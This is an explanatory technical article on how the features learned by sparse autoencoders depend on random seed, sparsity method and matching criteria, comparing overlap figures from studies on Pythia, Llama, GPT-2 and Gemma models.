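# How the Features Found by Sparse Autoencoders Depend on Random Seed and Training Choices

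## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a random seed changes in it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list, and many of the entries can be described plainly. For example, one responds to percent signs and another to adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Two SAEs trained on the same activity from different random starting points produce lists that overlap only in part. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found an overlap of 30% in one component of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Such partial overlap challenges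 some researchers' hope that a good enough SAE would list everything a model represents, because that hope assumes there is one list to find.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation vector for the token, a list of numbers that represents the results of the model's computation so far. In the small open model Pythia-70M, this list has 512 numbers and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions.

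When each number in such a vector is the output of one artificial neuron, the numbers are often hard to interpret one at a time, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

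One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks built for the purpose, but left open how far it carries over to real ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so these three overlap, each pair with an inner product of −1/2. If only one concept is present, measuring the vector along all three directions gives the right amount for that concept and negative numbers for the other two, so setting the negatives to zero recovers the concept exactly. But if all three concepts are present at equal strength, their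 vectors cancel and the result looks as if none were there. The arrangement works well as long as concepts seldom occur together, which is plausible for text, since few tokens relate to Korean and fewer still to both Korean and legal citations.

Neurons that respond to more than one concept do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons will respond to both concepts even though the directions do not overlap. In either case, the remedy is to look for the directions instead of interpreting individual neurons.

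### Encoder and decoder

An SAE conducts that search in two steps, an encoder followed by a decoder:

z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants a and b. The vector z has one entry for each latent, or unit of the SAE, and the function σ sets most entries to zero and lets none be negative. Each column of D is one latent's decoder vector, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The decoder vectors make up the dictionary, and the number of them, called its width, is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. Bricken and colleagues tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports widths up to 16 million on GPT-4.

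Training adjusts the SAE to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z),

the squared distance between activation and reconstruction, plus (in some designs) a penalty S for using too many latents, with λ setting its weight. Nothing in this formula tells a latent what to mean. People find that out afterwards, by looking at the texts on which the latent fires and describing what they have in common. So a latent is a part of the SAE, and a feature is the pattern or direction that people take it to stand for. A concept is something in the model itself, there whether or not any SAE picks it out.

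The three directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), can form a dictionary of width three. Suppose the encoder measures x along the same directions, with no constants, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the model represents the first concept at strength 2 and the second at strength 1, its activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder measures 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so after the ReLU only the first latent is active, at 1.5. The decoder returns 1.5d₁ = (1.5, 0). The squared error is about 0.75 and the activation's squared length is 3, so the SAE has captured three quarters of the squared length. But it has recovered the first concept at strength 1.5 instead of 2 and missed the second, because the overlap between the two directions cancelled the second one's signal.

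### Ways of forcing sparsity

A dictionary with more latents than the activation has dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways. SAEs narrow the choice by requiring that only a few latents be active at once, and their designs differ mainly in how they impose this requirement. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU with an L1 penalty, which makes S(z) the sum of all the latent activations. This penalizes a latent's strength as well as its presence, so it pushes every activation toward zero. An SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match. Holding the decoder vectors at length one prevents this. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case to illustrate a weakness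 of the ReLU itself. When a feature is absent, the encoder's value for it is low but sometimes above zero, so the ReLU lets some false positives through. Lowering the encoder's constant removes them but makes the SAE understate the feature's strength whenever it is present.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' answer, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass unchanged. The penalty depends on the number of active latents rather than the sum of their strengths. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no slope that ordinary training can use, so they substitute an estimate of the slope near the threshold. The designer still has to use trial and error to find the λ that gives the desired L0.

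The TopK SAE, which Gao and colleagues scaled up, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest values for each input and zeroes the rest, so k directly sets the sparsity. The drawback is that a token that carries almost no information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary by keeping the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs. In their tests, some inputs used a single latent while others used more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with one fixed threshold, so that an input's active latents do not depend on the other inputs in its batch.

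How well an SAE rebuilds its activations is its explained variance:

EV = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. On one layer of GPT-2, a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and k = 64 reached 0.89 in the experiments of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For a given design and width, fewer active latents generally mean lower explained variance.

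A high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but we would learn nothing from it. Shi and colleagues cite a less extreme case in which an SAE used 593 latents on a cluster around one high-variance direction, though disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

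An SAE's width can also overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop firing during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They kept this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Definitions of "dead" vary. For that extra loss, Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead after 20 batches without firing, or roughly 164,000 tokens, so a working latent that fires rarely could be counted as dead.

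### What a seed decides

Training an SAE uses random numbers, which come from a generator that starts from a single number called the seed. The same seed produces the same random numbers again. Which parts of training these numbers affect depends on how the experimenter wrote the program.

The random seed nearly always determines an SAE's starting weights. Training adjusts these weights in small steps, so the starting point can affect the final result. Often only the encoder or the decoder is generated randomly, and the other is copied from it. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) initializes the decoder as a copy of the encoder, and Gao and colleagues do the reverse. The seed may also determine the order in which the SAE sees its data and, if the run samples from a larger body of text, which activations it sees.

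Studies of "seed dependence" vary different subsets of these. Paulo and Belrose changed only the starting weights and fed every SAE the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues drew 8,192 activations at random for each training step from a store of about 262,000, but used the same seed for the drawing in every run. Both studies therefore measure the effect of initialization alone. Anyone who retrains an SAE with a new seed for everything, or on a new sample of text, changes more than these studies did and may see a larger difference. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excludes sampling variation by defining an SAE as identifiable if independent trainings on infinite data are guaranteed to reach approximately the same dictionary and the same codes z, apart from the order and sign of the entries.

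Sharing a seed can make SAEs look more alike than they otherwise would. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents well between neighbouring layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

### One reading, two sources

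What an SAE shows about a model depends on both the model and the SAE's dictionary. If two sets of SAE results differ, the model, the dictionary, or both may have changed, and we cannot tell which from the results alone.

The example in the plane shows that a rotation is enough to change how the autoencoder describes an activation without changing the quality of the reconstruction. If we rotate the three decoder vectors and the encoder by 60 degrees and feed in the same activation as before, (1.5, 0.87), one latent again fires at 1.5 and the squared error is again 0.75. But this latent points 60 degrees away from the one that fired the first time.

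Something similar happens with real dictionaries. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) used the same test on 15 dictionaries for one model to see whether pushing the model along a dictionary direction controls its behaviour. All 15 beat a random direction, which scored 13.4%, but three results at the same width and k were 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%. Reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would do well.

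This matters most to people who compare checkpoints, the saved copies of a model at different points in its training. Some want to know how an ability formed, as with the bilingual model, whose representations the researchers followed through training. Others want to know how further training changed a finished model, and in particular whether a concept kept its meaning. Bricken and colleagues list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses of a good decomposition, but such monitoring depends on the feature still meaning what it did when someone labelled it. Suppose a developer updates a model, trains a new SAE on it, and finds no counterpart to a latent that used to fire on deceptive text. The update may have removed the concept, but at the rate of overlap that Paulo and Belrose measured in Llama, about seven latents in ten would lack a counterpart even if the update had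 changed nothing.

Comparisons between unrelated models have the same difficulty. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares Pythia-70M with Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture. It uses a public dictionary with 32,768 latents for Pythia and a custom-made one with 12,288 for Mamba. The researchers acknowledge that this mismatch is a confound, but argue that the structure they find in Mamba is too distinctive for dictionary size to explain. A second Mamba dictionary of a different width would test this argument directly.

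An experimenter can also use the same dictionary for different models. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), a study of image generators edited to forget a concept, trained its SAEs only on the original model, froze them, and used them to read both the original and the edited model. Differences between the two readings therefore can't come from retraining the dictionary. But a dictionary trained on one model may fit the other badly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports this problem for the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final internal state into next-token predictions, where an SAE trained on the last checkpoint fails on early ones. The study also trained 32 separate SAEs, each on a different checkpoint. These reconstructed their own checkpoints, but their latents had no shared numbering, so latent 500 in one had no particular connection to latent 500 in the next. Crosscoders, which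 train one set of latents on several models at once, are an attempt to avoid both poor fit and differences caused by retraining.

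## How the latents of two dictionaries are matched and scored

A latent's position in its dictionary is arbitrary. If we shuffle the rows of an SAE's encoder matrix, their constants, and the columns of its decoder matrix in the same way, the SAE still produces the same reconstructions from the same latents, although latent 500 may now be latent 12,031. Two training runs could therefore produce the same latents but have almost all of them at different indices.

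Latent indices are informative when two runs start from the same weights. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In two of its three example pairs, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Those runs probably shared their starting weights, as the Gemma Scope SAEs did, and their agreement may be inflated in the same way.

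A comparison of independently initialized SAEs must begin with a matching, a rule that pairs the latents of one dictionary with those of the other.

### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one pairs

Most matching rules compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The simplest rule gives each latent i of dictionary A its nearest neighbour in dictionary B, the latent with the highest cosine:

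mᵢ = maxⱼ cos(dᵢᴬ, dⱼᴮ).

If mᵢ reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, latent i counts as shared. Several latents of A may have the same neighbour in B.

One-to-one matching forbids this. It gives every latent of A a different partner π(i) in B and chooses the pairing with the highest total,

Σᵢ cos(dᵢᴬ, d_π(i)ᴮ).

The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility, but its running time grows with the cube of the width. A blog post from EleutherAI, the research group of Paulo and Belrose, reports that matching dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and used more than 300 GB of memory.

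Suppose that two dictionaries have three latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches A1 and A2 to B1, with cosines of 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 to B3, with a cosine of 0.72. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so all three latents count as shared, and the mean cosine is 0.82. A one-to-one matching can use B1 only once. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2 at 0.40, for a total of 2.07. Pairing A2 with B1 leaves A1 with B2 at 0.20, for a total of 1.72. The algorithm chooses the higher total, so it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. Two of the three latents then count as shared, and the mean cosine is 0.69.

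Which count is better depends on the question. A1 and A2 are both so close to B1 that the cosine between A1 and A2 must be at least 0.57, so SAE A may have split between two latents something that SAE B covers with one. The nearest-neighbour count includes A2 because B has a latent pointing in roughly the same direction, while the one-to-one count excludes it because B has no separate latent for it.

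The result of the nearest-neighbour rule also depends on which dictionary we start from. Starting from B, the best cosines are 0.95, 0.40 and 0.72, so only two of the three latents have a counterpart. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages its nearest-neighbour score over both directions, which removes the asymmetry.

On real dictionaries such conflicts are rare. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced their nearest-neighbour rule with Hungarian matching, 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one rule were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian partner was usually the nearest neighbour, and that the choice of rule barely changed the fraction of latents they counted as shared. Both studies paired dictionaries of equal width. If A were much wider than B, a one-to-one matching would leave some of A's latents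 without a partner, and the two rules could differ far more.

Because the nearest-neighbour rule is cheap, Gerasimov and colleagues could apply it across many runs and score each latent separately. A latent's reappearance probability is the chance that an independently trained SAE contains a match for it. They estimate it as

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs in which mᵢ ≥ 0.7) / N,

where N is the number of other SAEs. They call a latent stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment N was 95, so a stable latent had to reappear in at least 91 SAEs and an unstable one in no more than four. A single pair of SAEs can't support this distinction, because a latent that reappears half the time has an even chance of looking shared.

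### The encoder and the 0.7 threshold

Decoder vectors don't show when a latent fires, so Paulo and Belrose match the latents twice, once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 is a fairly loose standard. Two vectors with that cosine are about 46 degrees apart, and the component of one along the other accounts for only 49% of its squared length. EleutherAI chose the threshold by looking at two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. A threshold of 0.7 excluded more than 99% of the latents on which they disagreed. The cosines also formed one high and one low cluster, which gives some support for using a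 single cut-off.

Where the cosines are mostly moderate, the threshold matters much more. Ghosh and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B on only 5 million tokens and compared it with their reference. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also passed the 0.7 threshold, and the mean decoder cosine was 0.45. Examples from their ReLU SAEs support the stricter count. In a pair whose encoder and decoder cosines averaged between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, and its partner to mathematical expressions, code and formatting symbols. In a pair above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs. The researchers picked one pair from each range, so the examples don't show how often latents with a moderate cosine differ in meaning.

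Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE designs. Raising it reduced the share of stable latents and increased the share of unstable ones in every design, but the ranking of the designs stayed the same. Whether one design is more repeatable than another therefore doesn't depend on setting the threshold at 0.7, although the percentage of latents that two dictionaries share does.

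The encoder requirement can greatly reduce the share of latents that count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a nearest neighbour with decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7% met Paulo and Belrose's full rule. That rule also requires one-to-one pairs, and the study didn't test the two requirements separately. Nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching give nearly the same results on language models, so the encoder requirement is the more likely cause of the gap.

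The percentage of shared latents also depends on whether it includes dead ones. In another of Jedryszek and Crook's setups, 12.5% of all latents were shared, but 22.5% of live latents were. They count a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1, rather than if it has fired recently.

### Averages over a whole dictionary

Many studies summarize the comparison in one number. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average of mᵢ over all latents of A, or 0.82 in the example. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which uses one-to-one matching:

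PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max_π Σᵢ |cos(dᵢᴬ, d_π(i)ᴮ)|,

where n is the width of each dictionary. The example gives 0.69. Despite the name, PW-MCC involves no correlation over data, only a comparison of decoder vectors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses "MCC" for an average correlation between activations, so two papers could report different MCCs for the same pair of SAEs.

The formula uses the absolute value because Song and colleagues treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering, rescaling and sign flips turn one into the other. Allowing sign flips is questionable for SAEs whose latents can't be negative, because a latent with a flipped decoder vector pushes the reconstruction the opposite way, yet PW-MCC would count it as a perfect match.

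To test PW-MCC, Song and colleagues generated data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and trained SAEs with 16 latents. Agreement between runs closely followed their agreement with the true directions, for both TopK and ReLU SAEs. But when they trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true directions, the runs scored 0.95 against the truth and only 0.77 against each other. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to spare latents, which allow each run to end up with any of several good versions of the same direction. The averaging probably contributes too, since the score against the truth covers only the best 80 pairs, while the score between runs covers all 160. Low PW-MCC is therefore weak evidence that the SAEs missed the true directions, especially in a language model, where the number of true directions is unknown.

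An average also doesn't show how agreement varies across latents. A PW-MCC of 0.60 could mean that every pair has a cosine of 0.60, in which case no latent passes the 0.7 threshold. It could also mean that half the pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.25, in which case half the latents pass and the rest are poorly matched.

### What random dictionaries would score

Even unrelated dictionaries get a positive score. Two random directions in d = 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with an expected absolute cosine of √(2/(πd)), or about 0.035. But a nearest-neighbour score takes the highest cosine among thousands of candidates. For m random candidates, the expected maximum is a little below √(2 ln m / d), which is about 0.18 for 16,384 latents in 512 dimensions. This baseline rises with dictionary width and falls with activation dimension, so the same MMCS can mean different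 things for different models. One-to-one scores need their own baseline, because the Hungarian algorithm also searches for high cosines but must give every latent a different partner.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every score alongside the score for random dictionaries. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. Five SAEs, for example, yield ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so one unusual run affects four results. In low-compute runs on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random baseline.

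Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found the same delay in a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the MMCS of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, 2.44 times the random baseline. For one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu reports an MMCS of 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline after sufficient training, across a range of dictionary widths.

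The highest possible ratio depends on the baseline, so these ratios don't show that the Pythia dictionaries agree better. The arithmetic model's baseline is about 0.30, and since no cosine exceeds 1, its ratio can't exceed about 3.3. Pythia-410M's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so its baseline is lower and allows a larger ratio. The formula (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline) would put both models on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. The arithmetic model would score about 0.61 on this scale.

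Scoring higher than random directions doesn't prove that two SAEs have learned the same thing about the model. Liu describes a procedure for restarting dead latents that raised MMCS to 0.888 at epoch 10, but MMCS then fell below that of SAEs trained without the procedure. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made these dictionaries look highly repeatable, but Liu attributes the spike to the training process rather than to learned structure.

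A tougher control is to train the SAEs on a network with random weights, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with GPT-2. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of thresholds, while SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable group. Scoring automatically written descriptions by how well they predict when a latent fires would not reliably have revealed this difference, because latents from the random network could still score highly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar weakness in other common evaluations. SAEs with directions or firing patterns constrained to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72.

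### Firing on the same tokens

Another approach is to run both SAEs on the same text and compare when their latents fire. If zₙᵢ is the activation of latent i on token n, the correlation between latent i of A and latent j of B is

rᵢⱼ = Σₙ (zₙᵢᴬ − z̄ᵢᴬ)(zₙⱼᴮ − z̄ⱼᴮ) / √[Σₙ (zₙᵢᴬ − z̄ᵢᴬ)² · Σₙ (zₙⱼᴮ − z̄ⱼᴮ)²],

where the bars denote averages over the tokens. These correlations can replace cosines in either matching rule, or they can serve as a check on pairs that the decoder vectors have already selected.

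*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosine rather than activation similarity because it takes less compute and reflects what a latent does to the reconstruction. The paper compared the two measures on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. This supports using it as a stand-in for activation similarity in those small dictionaries, but only for pairs above that threshold.

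*Beyond SAEs* used three seeds and matched the latents of dictionaries for CLIP, a model of images and text, once by decoder vectors and once by activations on 50,000 images. The dictionary designs ranked in the same order under both matchings. The choice of score affected the results more than the pairing rule, which made little difference here. For ReLU SAEs, the mean decoder cosine was 0.53 when latents were paired by decoder vectors and 0.50 when they were paired by activations, while the mean correlation between activations was 0.42 in both cases.

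Correlation depends on the text used to compute it, and a small sample may contain only a handful of informative cases for a latent that fires on one token in 100,000. Correlation also ignores direction, so it can't distinguish two latents that fire on the same tokens but add quite different vectors to the reconstruction, which could happen if two concepts nearly always occur together. Rising decoder agreement doesn't guarantee that the activations agree either. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and in functional tests lagged behind.

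### Testing a match by its effects

Functional tests check whether two matched latents do the same thing when a researcher intervenes on them. In a substitution test, the researcher replaces a latent with its match and measures the damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses substitution to check matches between different layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, with 100 sampled pairs in each setup. Gerasimov and colleagues also point to a benchmark for SAEs from different seeds, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders* (2026), which evaluates cosine matching and optimal transport by substitution and by ablation, the removal of a latent's contribution. A latent with little effect on the model can pass a substitution test with almost any partner, because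 replacing it does little damage.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, avoids this by judging the discrepancy relative to the size of the latent's own effect. The experiment uses DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that process images. Li subtracts one latent's contribution from every token at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and records the change in the output, δᴬ. Doing the same with the matched latent from another seed's SAE gives δᴮ. The output error is

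ε = Σ‖δᴮ − δᴬ‖² / Σ‖δᴬ‖²,

summed over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in exactly the right direction but at half the strength just passes.

Li tested 2,560 one-to-one pairs in each of three settings, and 12%, 41% and 70% passed. The pass rate was lowest for the SAEs with the most active latents, an average of 552 per token, and highest for SAEs with an average of 76. In a control where the second SAE had random, frozen decoder vectors, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed. Another control shows why decoder cosine can mislead. Li copied each SAE and shuffled the copy's encoder rows but not its decoder, so every latent had a partner with a cosine of exactly 1 that fired on the wrong tokens. All 640 of these pairs failed.

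The results support the 0.7 rule as a first filter. In all three settings, a pair passed only if both its encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7. Of the pairs that met this condition, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings, so 11% to 41% of the seemingly good matches had different effects.

Most of these outcomes are predictable without running the later layers. If we compare the two latents' contributions at the layer where the SAEs were trained, the error is

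1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations over the same tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. An MMCS or PW-MCC reflects only c. A pair with c = 0.9, ρ = 0.9 and equal strengths looks good on each measure separately, but its error is 0.38, too high to pass. Even with the most favourable r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², so staying within 0.25 requires cρ to be at least 0.87. At a decoder cosine of exactly 0.7, the error at that layer can't fall below 0.51, however well the activations agree.

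Li also checked whether the second SAE had split a latent into several, in which case those latents together should be able to replace it. Li fitted a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents to reproduce the missing contribution. In each setting, this passed for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of weak matches, so simple splitting explains few of the failures in these SAEs.

The error at the trained layer gave wrong predictions for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so it is a good screen that needs little compute. It can still miss differences that later layers magnify. On images not used to select it, one pair had an error of 0.178 at the trained layer and 0.451 at the output.

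## How far dictionaries agree when only the seed differs

Paulo and Belrose's main experiment uses Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training text. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of its sixth MLP, the feedforward part of a transformer layer. They trained all the SAEs on the same 8 billion tokens, from different starting weights. Under their matching rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents, leaving about 19,000 in each with no counterpart in the other.

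Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all and compared every pair. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each other SAE, only about 1% would have no match in all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so latents must differ widely in how likely they are to reappear. Paulo and Belrose also fitted curves to the share of latents found in only one SAE as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would have no counterpart however many SAEs were trained, though nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

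The 30% overlap comes from Llama 3.1 8B (called Llama 3 8B in the paper's abstract), the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested. Model size may not be the cause, because they used wider dictionaries for models with longer activation vectors, so the largest model also had the widest dictionary, with about 131,000 latents. Gerasimov and colleagues compared models at a fixed width of 16,384 latents and found more stability in the larger model. In Gemma 2 2B, 56% to 68% of latents were stable, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 48% in the much smaller GPT-2.

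### An earlier figure of 53%

In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI reported 53% overlap on Pythia-160M, using the same layer, width, amount of training and threshold as in the paper. The share of latents without a counterpart fell from 47% to 35% after one extra run, whereas in the paper it took nine runs to reach 35%. Neither text explains the difference. Both give the same average cosines, so the SAEs are probably the same and the counting method probably changed.

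The threshold may have been applied differently. EleutherAI describes a rule under which both cosines must exceed 0.7, but in some of the post's plots a latent counts as unshared if the average of its two cosines is below 0.7. A pair with an encoder cosine of 0.62 and a decoder cosine of 0.84 averages 0.73, so it would count as shared by its average but not under the stated rule. If the 53% came from averages, the stricter rule would lower it. Paulo and Belrose already gave 42% in the first version of their paper, in January 2025, and that is the figure to use.

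### Studies that found more agreement

Two earlier studies of GPT-2, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, suggested that seeds matter little. Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in both at more than 90%. In the second study, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared seeds visually by plotting each latent's highest decoder cosine with any latent from another seed, and concluded that standard SAEs learn similar features from different seeds.

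Paulo and Belrose offer two reasons for the gap. The earlier SAEs used a ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK, and they had fewer latents. The evidence for the first reason is strong. When Paulo and Belrose trained several designs on GPT-2, the ones with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on one GPT-2 layer with 16,384 latents in each dictionary. With about 62 latents active per token, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable and 0.3% were unstable. With 64 active, 52% of a TopK SAE's latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The ReLU SAE's reconstruction was less accurate, with an explained variance of 0.83 against 0.89 for the TopK SAE.

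Width is a less convincing explanation here, although wider dictionaries overlap less when nothing else changes. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia SAEs. About 26,000 were still alive after training in the SAE they analysed, so it was narrower only if we exclude dead latents. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents, so some were narrower than Paulo and Belrose's and others much wider.

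SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty don't always agree across seeds either. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs of this design to preserve GPT-2's next-token predictions instead of reconstructing its activations, and different seeds produced quite different features. Adding a loss term for reconstructing the activations of later layers restored the agreement. They took this as a sign that many different sets of features can lead to the same predictions, by different routes through the rest of the network.

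Song and colleagues reported high agreement with TopK SAEs, so the L1 penalty can't explain the agreement in their case. The mean PW-MCC, which is an average cosine, was 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. A mean of 0.82 doesn't imply that 82% of latents are shared. Of the matched Pythia pairs, 83% had a cosine of at least 0.58, so the share above 0.7 can't be higher than 83%, and Paulo and Belrose's encoder requirement would probably reduce it further.

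| Study | Model and site | Width | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth MLP | 32,768 | Share of latents that pass the encoder and decoder tests | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP | about 131,000 | The same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Share of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | about 75% |
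| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine of one-to-one pairs | 0.82 |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | The same | 0.79 |

All the SAEs in the table are TopK. The difference in scores explains only part of the gap between 42% and 0.82. Paulo and Belrose's pairs averaged 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 elsewhere, so their overall mean must be below 0.72. This comparison is rough, because those averages seem to combine encoder and decoder cosines. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as wide and took activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, instead of from an MLP. They reported the highest PW-MCC from several sparsity levels, so 0.82 is a best case. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which would tend to narrow the gap, because longer training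 raises overlap.

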